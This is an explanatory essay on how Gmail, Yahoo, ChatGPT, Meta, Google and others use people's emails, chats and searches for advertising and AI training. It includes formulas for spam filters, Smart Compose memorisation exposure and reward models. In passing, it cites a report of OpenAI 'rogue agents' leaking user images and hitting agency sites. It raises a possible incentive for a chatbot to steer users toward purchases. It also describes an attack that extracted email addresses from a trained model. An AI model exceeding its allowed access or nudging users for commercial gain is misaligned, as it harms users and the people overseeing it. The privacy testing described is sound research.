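Microsoft used Gmail's use of this practice to promote its own email service. In February 2013 it launched a national campaign, *Don't Get Scroogled by Gmail*, which gave the example of a woman who tells a friend she is leaving her husband and then sees ads from divorce lawyers. Microsoft also complained that Gmail users couldn't opt out of ads chosen from their messages. In a telephone poll of 1,006 American adults that Microsoft commissioned, 70% didn't know or didn't believe that any major email provider scanned personal mail to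 target ads. When told about the practice, 88% disapproved, including 52% who disapproved strongly.

Microsoft had an obvious interest in these results, although the reported wording of the questions was reasonably neutral. The campaign itself used less neutral language, accusing Google of "going through" people's mail. *Much like Google, Microsoft also scans your email* (Mitchell, 2013) pointed out that Microsoft's software scanned Outlook.com mail too, for a different purpose. Gmail kept growing and had more than 1.2 billion users by 2017. That doesn't mean they approved of having their mail scanned to choose advertisements, since most people in Microsoft's poll hadn't known this happened.

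### The end of scanning in Gmail

Google stopped scanning email for ads in its education accounts first. These accounts had ads off by default, but a spokeswoman had confirmed that the company "scans and indexes" all of their email, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Google Abandons Scanning of Student Email Accounts* (2014). In April 2014, Google announced in *Protecting students with Google Apps* (Bout, 2014) that it had permanently removed ad scanning from these accounts, which more than 30 million students, teachers and administrators used. It also removed the switch that let administrators turn ads on. Google said it was making similar changes for businesses and governments.

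Google kept scanning messages in free consumer accounts for another three years. On 23 June 2017, Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, announced in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (Greene, 2017) that later that year Google would stop scanning consumer Gmail to personalise ads. Greene said this would match the paid business version, then called G Suite, and bring Gmail's ads into line with those in other Google products. Gmail would still show ads, but Google would choose them using the user's ad settings and other information instead of the text of messages.

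The post opens with G Suite's growth among large companies, so Google probably also wanted to reassure business customers who didn't distinguish between the two versions. It was also settling a lawsuit over the scanning. In that settlement it promised to stop for only three years, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Ready to Approve Gmail Data-Mining Deal*. When the judge asked why the promise wasn't permanent, Google's lawyer said the company needed to be able to adapt to changing regulation. Those three years are over, leaving Google's own public commitment.

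### Yahoo and AOL

Other companies continued to scan email. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2018 that Oath, the Verizon subsidiary that then owned Yahoo and AOL, was offering advertisers a service that analysed more than 200 million Yahoo Mail inboxes for clues about what people might buy. Oath also scanned AOL Mail. It told the newspaper that it scanned only commercial email, such as messages from shops, and that users could opt out.

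Yahoo's published terms allowed more than that. Its *FAQ for communications products & analysis of photos, attachments & other content*, a page online in April 2024, says that Yahoo's systems may analyse all content, including personal messages, when people send, receive or store it. The software looks for keywords, which can affect the ads in the inbox and the interest categories Yahoo assigns to the user. After software removes identifying details, employees may look at some commercial emails, such as airline receipts, and use them to build templates that help the software read similar messages. Yahoo also analyses some messages from banks. Opting out of interest-based ads also stops the analysis of messages for advertising.

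Yahoo still treats the inbox as an advertising asset. In March 2026 its chief revenue officer, Rob Wilk, told advertisers that "the combination of mail, search, and content" showed consumer demand almost as it happened, according to Yahoo (2026). His statement doesn't establish which parts of a message Yahoo's software now uses. At the same event, Yahoo introduced a planner that picks out appointments and tasks from people's email, and a format that lets advertisers place their own dates beside those entries. The format's first customer was the tax-preparation company H&R Block, which used it for filing deadlines. AOL now has a different owner, Bending Spoons, according to Fortune's *AOL*, so Yahoo's rules are no longer a reliable guide to AOL Mail.

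### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no ads, nor do business and education accounts. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising helps cover the high cost of running the cheaper plans, which is similar to the reason given for Gmail's ads in 2004.

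Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer and are labelled. Someone planning a meal might see one for groceries. OpenAI's software chooses ads based on the subject and intent of the current chat, the ad's wording, the web page it links to, and the advertiser's hints about which contexts would suit it. If ad personalisation is on, the software can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's record of viewing, hiding or clicking on ads. These details come from OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026.

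OpenAI said in February that when several ads could fit a chat, it would put the most relevant one first. By October, it was also considering how much each advertiser had bid. This is normal in online advertising, but it means the ad a user sees may not be the most useful one.

OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics. It shows none in temporary chats or to users it believes are under 18. These protections also depend on software reading the chats. To keep an ad away from a question about headaches, the software has to recognise that the question is about health, and OpenAI estimates a user's age partly from the general topics they discuss.

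Users have more control than Gmail's users had:

| What the user does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Turns off use of past chats and memory | Ads depend more on the current chat |
| Turns off ad personalisation | Ads continue, using the current chat but no other chats or ad history |
| Deletes ads data | OpenAI stops using it for ads and removes it within 30 days; the chats stay |
| Chooses the ad-free version of the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation |
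| Pays for Plus or Pro | No ads |

ChatGPT Go subscribers see ads even though they pay, and they can't use the ad-free option offered on the Free plan. To avoid ads, they have to upgrade to a more expensive plan or switch to Free and use that option.

In March, OpenAI said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but didn't publish the metrics. By 11 August, it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

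Later that month OpenAI added advertising to its European privacy policy. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis, examines the policy in detail. The policy sets out three modes for Free and Go users. In the personalised mode, OpenAI needs the user's consent to use account details, the user's content and earlier chats. In the generic mode, it uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. It does so on the basis of "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that lets a company use personal data without consent if the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. The third mode is free and has no ads, but comes with extra restrictions.

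Cornelißen points out that only ChatGPT's generic mode chooses ads without using people's chat histories, though press coverage often says this of ChatGPT in general. He also notes that no regulator or court has approved OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest, a legal basis that has led to several disputes in Europe over other companies' advertising. For now the generic mode matters more in Europe, because OpenAI's help page says that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

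### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and ads on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. The change didn't initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their general ad preferences but couldn't switch off this use of their chats. The ads can appear long after the chat and in a different app, which makes Meta's design closer to Gmail's profiles than to an ad under a ChatGPT answer, and harder for users to notice.

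Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, according to a company statement current in May 2026, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes. In December 2025, Dan Taylor, a Google advertising executive, disputed a report that the company was telling advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026. Google does run ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users*. A user who asks the same question in Google Search and in Gemini may therefore see ads in Search but not in Gemini, although Google's AI writes both answers.

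Anthropic went further in February 2026 and said that Claude would remain free of ads. It has used this promise in its marketing, much as Microsoft criticized Gmail's scanning in its ads in 2013. Commercial motives don't make the promise false, and Anthropic would find it embarrassing to break after advertising it widely, but it is a company policy that Anthropic could change.

### Whether it matters that advertisers never see the text

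The next table compares Gmail's original design, as Google and its critics described it, with ChatGPT's.

| | Gmail in 2004 | ChatGPT in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text the software uses | the email the user is opening | the current chat; with personalisation on, also past chats and memories |
| Who wrote it | often someone who had not agreed to Google's terms | the user and ChatGPT |
| What the company keeps for ads | nothing about individual users, according to Google | ad history and topics, which the user can delete |
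| What the advertiser receives | nothing from the email; the user's IP address after a click | total views and clicks, without names or chats |
| Sensitive subjects | no ads sold against certain words | no ads near health, mental health or politics |
| Ways to refuse | none within Gmail | turn off personalisation, accept lower limits or pay |

Google and OpenAI have both defended their ads by pointing out that advertisers don't see what people write. This is an important protection, because a clinic that advertises in ChatGPT can't look up who asked about a disease. OpenAI also says it never sells user data. Choosing an ad from the current chat alone adds little intrusion, since ChatGPT has to process that text anyway, whereas Gmail could have delivered the mail without analysing it. ChatGPT also has the better case on consent, since the user has accepted OpenAI's terms, although a sister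 whose illness the user describes has not.

An advertiser can learn something about a conversation without seeing it. Suppose a law firm advertises to people discussing separation, and a woman clicks on the ad below her chat. The firm's website receives her IP address, as any website does, and the firm can guess what she was talking about. OpenAI says it has guardrails against very narrow targeting, which should make such guesses less precise. Divorce isn't one of the sensitive subjects it names, though its list isn't complete. If she messages the firm through the ad, the firm sees those messages.

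Advertisers can also profit from text they never see. Calo (2008) argued in *Gmailosaurus* that Gmail let Google's advertisers use the content of their competitors' business emails to compete with them. If a plumber emailed a customer a quote for a bathroom, a rival plumber's ad could appear next to it. The rival wouldn't know the price, but the ad would reach the customer while she was considering the quote. The same could happen in ChatGPT if she pasted in the quote and asked whether it was fair.

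Ads in ChatGPT raise a further problem that ads in Gmail didn't, because Google didn't write people's emails. OpenAI's model writes the answer above the ad, and OpenAI might earn more if that answer made the reader keener to buy. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the model, that advertisers can't influence answers, and that ChatGPT has no access to the ad by default. These are sensible precautions against interference by advertisers, but OpenAI still has an incentive to prefer a chatbot that leads people towards purchases, and an outsider would struggle to detect a slight change in that direction.

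The defence also doesn't cover what OpenAI itself knows. OpenAI says in its European policy that advertisers and data partners send it information about people, such as their purchases, which it uses to make ads more relevant. OpenAI can therefore combine a person's purchases with their conversations, even though the advertiser can't. The most important change in Gmail also took place inside Google, when software that had matched ads to single messages began building profiles. Advertisers didn't need to see any more text for this.

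For this reason, the personalisation setting affects a user's privacy more than the rule about advertisers does. A chat can influence only the ads beside it when personalisation is off, but when it is on, the man's earlier conversations can also influence the ads he sees today. OpenAI won't place an ad below his question about headaches, but its announcement and help page don't rule out using that question to help choose an ad below his next request for a recipe.

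## Training software on email, documents and searches

Email providers trained software on private writing before chatbot companies did. They have trained spam filters on people's mail for more than twenty years, and Google has trained two writing tools on very large collections of Gmail messages. These older tools could output much less than a chatbot can, which limits how much of that mail they can reveal.

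### Spam filters

Spammers keep changing their wording, so a filter with fixed rules soon stops working. A simple learning filter counts words instead. When a user reports a message as spam, the filter adds its words to the spam count, and when a user rescues a message from the junk folder, it adds them to the count for wanted mail. To judge a new message, it starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

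odds of spam = starting odds × (share of spam with the word ÷ share of wanted mail with the word) × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If the message contains "refinance", which appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, the odds rise to 20 to 1 because the word is 20 times as common in spam. If it also contains "neurologist", which appears in 0.01% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Modern filters are more complicated, but they still learn from which messages users mark as spam.

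Google uses spam reports in this way, according to *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, a help page current in November 2026. The company anonymises or aggregates the reports, along with people's choices to accept or reject spelling suggestions, and may use them to improve its filters, spell checker and autocomplete. Few people mind, because the filter benefits the people whose mail it learns from and only sorts wanted messages from spam. Nobody could reconstruct an email about headaches from a filter that now counts "neurologist" slightly more towards wanted mail.

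### Smart Reply

In November 2015 Google launched Smart Reply, a tool that used people's email to write new text. It reads an incoming message and offers three short answers. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" it suggested "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reports that the tool helped write 10% of replies people sent from phones in Inbox, a Gmail app of the time.

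Google's engineers took messages and replies from a sample of accounts, and added personal messages that nobody had answered. After cleaning, they had 238 million messages, of which 153 million had no reply. They trained one model to predict whether a message would get a reply, so that the tool would not suggest replies to newsletters. The tool made suggestions for about 11% of messages. The engineers trained another model on the answered messages to estimate how probable each possible reply was.

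The cleaning removed much of what could identify someone. Software replaced names, phone numbers, web addresses, email addresses and rare words with placeholders. It also cut greetings, sign-offs and quoted text. Google encrypted the data at every stage. Engineers could see only statistics about anonymised sentences that many users had written, which made the system harder to debug.

The strongest protection came from the way the tool chose its suggestions. For an incoming message *o*, it looked for

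*r*\* = the reply *r* in *R* with the highest probability P(*r* | *o*),

where *R* is a fixed list of approved replies. Engineers built the list from the most frequent anonymised sentences, a few million in all. Software grouped these by meaning, and human raters checked the groups. The search discarded any sentence that was not on the list, so even if the model had memorised a line from someone's private letter, Smart Reply couldn't show it. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, and a list of frequent sentences leaves those out.

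Kannan and colleagues used the list mainly to stop the model from suggesting ungrammatical replies, or answers such as "thanks hon!" to a stranger, rather than to protect privacy. A chatbot has no such list, because its users want answers that nobody has written before.

### Smart Compose

Smart Compose, which Google launched in 2018, finishes users' sentences as they type. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of about 8 billion English messages after cleaning, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing, and another 9 billion messages in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The model learned to predict each word of an email from the words before it, the subject, the date and time, the writer's region and, in a reply, the email being answered. Someone else had often written that earlier email, so training on it raised the same consent problem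 as Gmail's advertising.

Google cleaned the messages much as it had for Smart Reply, and again nobody on the project could look at them. The English model used only the 50,000 most frequent words. It still learned gender stereotypes from the messages, suggesting "Did you want to meet him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse. Google removed all suggestions containing a gendered pronoun.

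Gmail also trains a second, much smaller model for each user on the mail that person has sent in the past few months. It blends the two:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(shared)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the personal model. Suggestions matched people's actual typing most often when α was 0.4. In a test account, the shared model completed the "sm" in "Will this work for sm" as "small group?", while the blend suggested "smartcompose?", a word from that account's mail. Only the shared model counts as training use, because the personal model is personalisation.

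A shared model might complete one person's sentence with another person's secret. To test for this, researchers planted phrases of random words in Smart Compose's training data, some of them once and others up to 10,000 times. After training, they ranked each planted phrase against all other possible phrases of the same form, according to the probability the model gave them. They measured memorisation by a number called exposure:

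exposure = log₂(number of possible phrases) − log₂(rank of the planted phrase)

If there are about a million possible phrases (2²⁰) and the model ranks the planted phrase 1,024th (2¹⁰), the exposure is 20 − 10 = 10. Someone guessing in the model's order would need about a thousandth as many guesses as it would take to try every phrase. Phrases that made up about one in a billion of the training sequences had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10, too low for the researchers to extract the phrase.

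Chen and colleagues say they tested extensively to make sure that the model memorised only common phrases used by multiple users. This is good evidence that the model didn't memorise a secret that one person typed once. The evidence is weaker for a secret that a group shares, such as the name of an unannounced product that hundreds of employees mention every day, because many users type it. Google also tested its own system, and outsiders had no access to the data.

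The model's small size helps explain the result. One design that Chen and colleagues tested had about 80 million weights and was trained on some 6.4 billion messages, or 80 messages for every weight, so it could store only a tiny part of its training text. The product also shows only short suggestions to which the model assigns a high enough probability. Chatbots are far larger, write at length on whatever a user asks, and may be trained on text that includes the kinds of names and rare words Google removed here.

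Even a model that only suggests replies can reveal its training data. In one experiment, the strongest attack on such a model recovered 32 email addresses. Adding a measured amount of random noise during training, a method called differential privacy, reduced that number to zero. Google's cleaning should have removed any addresses from Smart Reply's training data, but the experiment shows that protecting privacy depends on this cleaning as well as on keeping the output short.

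### Gmail and Google Docs today

Google now has three settings for its *smart features*, which read people's content to offer conveniences. One covers features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, such as Smart Compose. Another covers Google Workspace as a whole and lets Gemini in Gmail use Drive files. The third lets other Google products use the content, for example to show a restaurant booking in Maps. All three are off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, according to Google's help page as of August 2026.

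When a smart feature is on, Google may also use the person's content to improve it. Google says on the same help page that it built Smart Compose using "aggregated Gmail data". Switching the feature off stops any further use of this kind, but Google warns that what it has already learned may remain even if the user deletes the content, as can happen with a chatbot.

Google has a stricter rule for general models. It says it doesn't use Workspace content "without permission" to train the generative models behind Gemini, Search and other systems outside Workspace. If a subscriber asks Gemini to summarise an email in Gmail, Google doesn't train on the email or store the request without permission. In April 2026, Google wrote more simply in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* that it "does not train its foundational AI models, including Gemini, on your personal emails".

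That statement leaves out an exception. People with personal accounts can connect their email and documents to the Gemini app or Google Search, through a feature called Personal Intelligence, to get personalised answers. They can also share an email by sending Gemini a screenshot. In both cases Google handles the content under the rules of the receiving service, and may train models on it. Google may therefore train on an email that its owner shares with the Gemini app, but not on the same email when Gemini summarises it inside Gmail, a difference few users will expect.

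### The Gmail dispute of November 2025

On 20 November 2025 the YouTuber Dave Jones warned on X that Gmail had automatically opted users in to AI training on their messages. The post reached 7.9 million viewers, according to PPC Land. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning the same day. Google replied on 21 November that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that "we do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model" (quoted in BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*).

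Malwarebytes corrected its article a day later. The corrected text, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025), says that Google had reworded and moved old settings, and that Malwarebytes had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". Malwarebytes found no sign in Google's documents that Google trained its generative models on Gmail. It couldn't determine whether the settings were on by default, because Google called them opt-in but some users found them already on. The correction was incomplete, because the article still told readers to switch off both settings, "or AI training may continue".

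Google was right that the viral claim about Gemini was false, but its denial covered only Gemini. A reader could easily have concluded that Google trains nothing on Gmail, even though its researchers had described training on billions of messages and its help page still allowed it to use content to improve smart features.

Two Google users had already sued on 11 November, filing *Thele v. Google* as a proposed class action in a federal court in San Jose, California. According to Insurance Journal (2025), they alleged that Google had "secretly" turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet in October, and that users, who previously had to opt in, now had to search through privacy settings to turn it off. Their complaint was about access to private messages, which is a broader issue than training.

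Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her main reason: "plaintiffs have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking". American federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, but these two had described only what Gemini could have read. According to Wen, a litigation lawyer, the judge also refused to consider an order against future harm because the users could remove the risk by disabling the feature.

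The ruling didn't decide whether Google had turned Gemini on without consent. It also sets a test that is hard for an email user to pass. The judge noted that the plaintiffs hadn't seen their data used in advertisements or personalised suggestions, but software can read a mailbox without leaving any sign that its owner could notice. She let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had done so.

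### Outlook, Word and Excel

Microsoft had almost the same dispute a year earlier. In November 2024, posts on X claimed that a setting in Word and Excel called "connected experiences", on by default, let Microsoft train AI on people's documents. Microsoft replied on X that in its Microsoft 365 apps "we do not use customer data to train LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind chatbots). It said the setting only enabled features that need the internet, such as several people editing a document together.

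That answer understated what the setting covers. Some connected experiences download templates or pictures, but others send what the user has written to Microsoft's servers for analysis. These include translation, design suggestions for slides, and Editor, which suggests changes to spelling and style. A user who turns them off in the account's privacy settings loses those tools. None of this shows that Microsoft trained a model on anyone's documents, but users could learn almost nothing from the word "experiences", and people assumed it meant what they feared.

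Microsoft had made a similar promise about email in August 2024, when it announced that it would train models on consumers' activity in Copilot, Bing and its news service MSN, but not on the contents of their emails. Its general consumer terms are broader than these promises. They let Microsoft use people's content to the extent necessary to improve its products and services, so users have to rely on the promises.

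| Consumer account | Gmail and Google Docs | Outlook and Office |
|---|---|---|
| Features that read content | spam filter, smart features, Gemini | junk filter, Editor, translation, Copilot |
| Can the company use content to improve its features? | yes, while smart features are on | yes, under its general terms |
| Does it train general models on the content? | no, unless the user shares it with the Gemini app or Search | no, according to Microsoft |
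| Date of the statements | August to November 2026 | August and November 2024 |

### Zoom, Dropbox, Slack and Adobe

Between August 2023 and June 2024, four other companies had to explain themselves after customers found wording or a setting that seemed to allow the use of their content for AI. In each case the news spread within days.

| Company | What customers found | What the company said it did | What it changed |
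|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, August 2023 | terms that gave it a broad licence over customers' content, for purposes including machine learning | trained on meetings only with the customer's consent | promised not to train on calls or chats without consent, then dropped the exception for consent |
| Dropbox, December 2023 | a switch for sharing data with outside AI companies, already on | sent OpenAI only the files needed to answer a user's request, and allowed no training | its chief executive apologised for the confusion and promised clearer explanations |
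| Slack, May 2024 | a policy of analysing messages and files to develop AI models | trained tools that rank search results and suggest channels and emoji, but no generative models | stated this limit in the policy, and kept the opt-out default |
| Adobe, June 2024 | new terms, which users had to accept, on automated and manual access to their work | reviewed content for illegal material and never trained its image generator on customers' files | wrote into its terms that it wouldn't train generative AI on customers' work |

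Zoom's terms had been in place since March 2023, but hardly anyone noticed until a technology website wrote about them on 6 August. The company's first correction, a day later, still allowed training with consent. Critics pointed out that the person who ran the account gave that consent, and everyone else in the meeting could only accept it or leave. By 11 August Zoom had removed the consent exception and promised not to train its own or anyone else's models on customers' audio, video, chats, shared screens or attachments.

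Dropbox's critics were wrong about training, but when a person asked Dropbox's new tool a question about a file, it did send part of that file to another company, and many users hadn't known that this could happen. Adobe's terms only partly explain the distrust it faced. Many of its customers are artists, who already suspected that image generators would copy their work and take their jobs. Adobe made one exception on training, for pictures that people submit to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for images.

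Slack is the most instructive of the four because it did train on customers' messages. Its models were narrow, like Smart Reply, and Slack said they couldn't reproduce what people wrote. But the opt-out was poor, because only an organisation could refuse, and it had to email Slack to do so. Employees couldn't opt out themselves, even if they had written to colleagues about something as private as an illness.

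In all four cases, the terms allowed much more than the companies were doing, by the companies' own account. Broad terms let a company do something new without asking customers again, which is what customers feared. Public anger led Zoom to change its published promises within a week and Adobe within about two weeks. Nobody outside the companies could check whether anything else changed.

### Searches and uploaded pictures

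Google treats what people type into Search more like a chat than an email. It announced new history settings in late May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026), and began moving users to them over the following months. The main one, Search Services History, covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. If a user had the older activity setting on, the new one is on too.

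Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists the data saved under this setting, including search queries, answers from AI Mode, places a person views in Maps, articles they read and advertisements they click on. If the "Save media" box is ticked, Google also keeps images, uploaded files, and audio and video recordings. It may use the history to train generative AI models. According to 9to5Google, saved media help improve the models behind AI Mode, Translate and Lens, a camera search tool.

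Before training on the data or showing it to reviewers, Google disconnects it from the account and runs filters to remove identifying and sensitive details. It asks permission before showing media to outside reviewers. Google keeps the training data for up to four years, even if the user has chosen a shorter retention period for their history. Min's *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* reports that users can have their history deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months. If a woman who has chosen three months photographs a rash with Lens on 1 December 2026, the photo leaves her history around 1 March 2027, but Google may keep a disconnected copy for training until late 2030 or beyond, depending on when it made the copy.

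Turning the setting off protects future activity unless the user sends feedback, but Google can still use old history that the user hasn't deleted. School and university accounts are exempt from the training. Google says in *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* that these accounts will begin to receive the new settings in November 2026, or in 2027 in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria.

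At first, people who refused training also lost their search history and the ability to resume conversations in AI Mode. On 30 November 2026, Google announced a separate control in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). It lets people keep their history while refusing to let Google train on their future activity in Search, Maps and Shopping. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, the control will reach users over the coming months and Google gave no reason for introducing it.

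The new control separates storage from training, as Christakis had recommended for chatbots. But training on searches is still on by default, so someone who finds the control in 2027 may already have contributed months of searches and pictures.

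## How chats become training data, and which providers use them by default

Google doesn't train its general models on emails that stay in Gmail, but most chatbot companies train theirs on consumer chats unless the user opts out. None of these companies has published the whole process, but their statements and the field's standard methods give a rough outline.

### From a chat to a training example

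A company first decides which chats it may use. It leaves out chats from business accounts, temporary chats and chats from people who have switched training off, but exceptions let it use some of these anyway. Christakis found that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides an opt-out at two companies, OpenAI and xAI. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports a similar rule at Anthropic. Anthropic may also use chats that its safety classifiers have flagged, whatever the user's setting. That exception was still in the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms.

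The company then removes details that could identify the user. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to "reduce" the personal information in its training data. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI deletes account details and then runs a version of Privacy Filter, software that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter for developers and describes it as a small model that takes context into account, which is necessary because "Florence" may be a person or a city. Anthropic gives less detail. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions "a combination of tools and automated processes" that filter or obscure sensitive data.

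The man with the headaches could still be recognisable without his name, for example if he writes that he teaches chemistry at the only school on a small island and that his mother-in-law has just had a stroke. Three people who know OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details can survive anonymisation, Constantin reports.

The companies don't disclose what share of the remaining chats they train on. ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week, and many ask for similar things, so OpenAI would gain little from training on every chat. Companies probably prefer chats in which the model did badly or the subject was hard, though this is a guess. Users can't estimate the odds that a particular chat of theirs will be chosen.

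Some chats go to people who judge or rewrite the model's replies. King and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's policies both mention human review for training. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI as an early example of training on user interactions. In that project, contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others.

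The written answers serve for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The training program adjusts the weights to make the contractor's answer more likely. The rankings serve to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies. Suppose one reply tells the man which symptoms need a doctor the same day, another tells him not to worry, and a rater prefers the first. The reward model gives the replies scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the difference determines how likely it considers that choice:

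P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions give the raters' actual choices a high probability. The chatbot then writes new replies to many questions, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more common.

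The training method affects how much of the man's own text a chatbot could later repeat. In a common form of fine-tuning, the model learns to produce only the reply, using the user's message as context, so it doesn't learn to produce his words directly. Replies often echo the question, though, so the model would still train on a phrase such as "since your headaches began three weeks ago". A reward model also learns from his question, but it produces only a score. Training on the full transcript teaches the model to produce his words directly. Companies don't say which of these methods they use on consumer chats. Christakis found that they use "improve the model" for all of them, and for building safety classifiers, debugging and analysing product use.

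Deleting a chat doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, and the company may also be unable to delete the training copy. In September 2026, after images leaked from its internal systems, OpenAI said it couldn't link them to user accounts. Without that link, a company can't warn the people affected, and it would also struggle to find the training copy when someone deletes the original.

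| Step | What companies disclose | What they don't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing chats | the accounts, settings and modes that exclude a chat | how many eligible chats they use, and how they pick them |
| Removing identifiers | some of the kinds of detail they remove | how often their filters miss something in real chats |
| Rating and rewriting | that people review some chats (Google and OpenAI) | how many chats they rate or rewrite for training |
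| Training | that chats improve their models | whether a chat goes into fine-tuning, a reward model or a safety classifier |
| After training | that opting out covers only new chats | which models have learned from a given person's chats |

### What six American companies' policies allowed in 2025

The most detailed study of these policies is by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had founded an industry group on AI safety. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening an account with each chatbot to find the documents that a new user sees.

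The team then sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, and a second member checked each person's work. The law was a useful standard because all six companies must follow it and it requires a privacy policy to describe a company's practices comprehensively. Most of the policies did not do this. The team had to read six documents, including four question-and-answer pages, to find out what OpenAI did with chats.

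King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. This is a reasonable reading of the documents, but the evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed the practice and let users opt out. Google and Meta said only that they could use chats for training. Amazon's policies didn't mention AI training at all, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their summary table marks Amazon as "not specified".

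The study is less clear about uploaded files. According to its text, Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on files that people attach to a question, while Microsoft ruled out using their contents. But the summary table lists Amazon and OpenAI as unspecified for documents, and lists Meta as training on them. The text and table are also inconsistent about whether Google trains on images. Companies clearly reserve broad rights over uploads, but the study doesn't establish which companies train on which kinds of file. Someone who attaches a neurologist's letter to a chat may therefore be making it available for training, which would not happen if they only stored it in Google Drive.

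Chats also reveal sensitive facts in more detail than a form would. King and colleagues give the example of HIV, where a person may disclose in a chat how they caught the virus as well as the diagnosis. Only Microsoft said that it removed specific kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and addresses. It also said it blurred faces in images. Amazon, Google and Meta made no commitment to de-identify chats for training. The team acknowledges that companies may do more than they write down. OpenAI has since described its own filter.

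The study also reports that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. For Google, this applied to teenagers who had opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, it is an inference from their policies, which didn't describe any different treatment for users under 18. The evidence on Amazon is especially weak, because the company accepted users from the age of 13 according to the study's text but not according to its table. Microsoft said it didn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic barred minors but didn't check ages. In July 2026, it added to its policy that it may ask users to confirm their age, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

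### Defaults in 2026

Christakis repeated the exercise for five services, using documents and settings screens collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Training was on by default in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Christakis writes in the study's summary that every major provider now trains by default, but the study's table is less definite about DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy allowed training and mentioned a right to opt out, but did not make clear what the default was or where to find the setting.

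Paying for a consumer plan doesn't change the default in ChatGPT or Claude. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google exempted prompts from subscribers to one of its paid plans, but Christakis covers Google's paid consumer plans and lists no such exemption. The earlier exemption may have applied to Gemini inside Gmail and Docs, which has its own rules.

Grok is available on the social network X and on its own website, under separate terms. Under X's terms of 15 January 2026, prompts and replies are users' "Content", which X may use for any purpose, including training. Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out in the privacy settings. Users who opt out are relying on X to limit its use of their chats more than the terms require.

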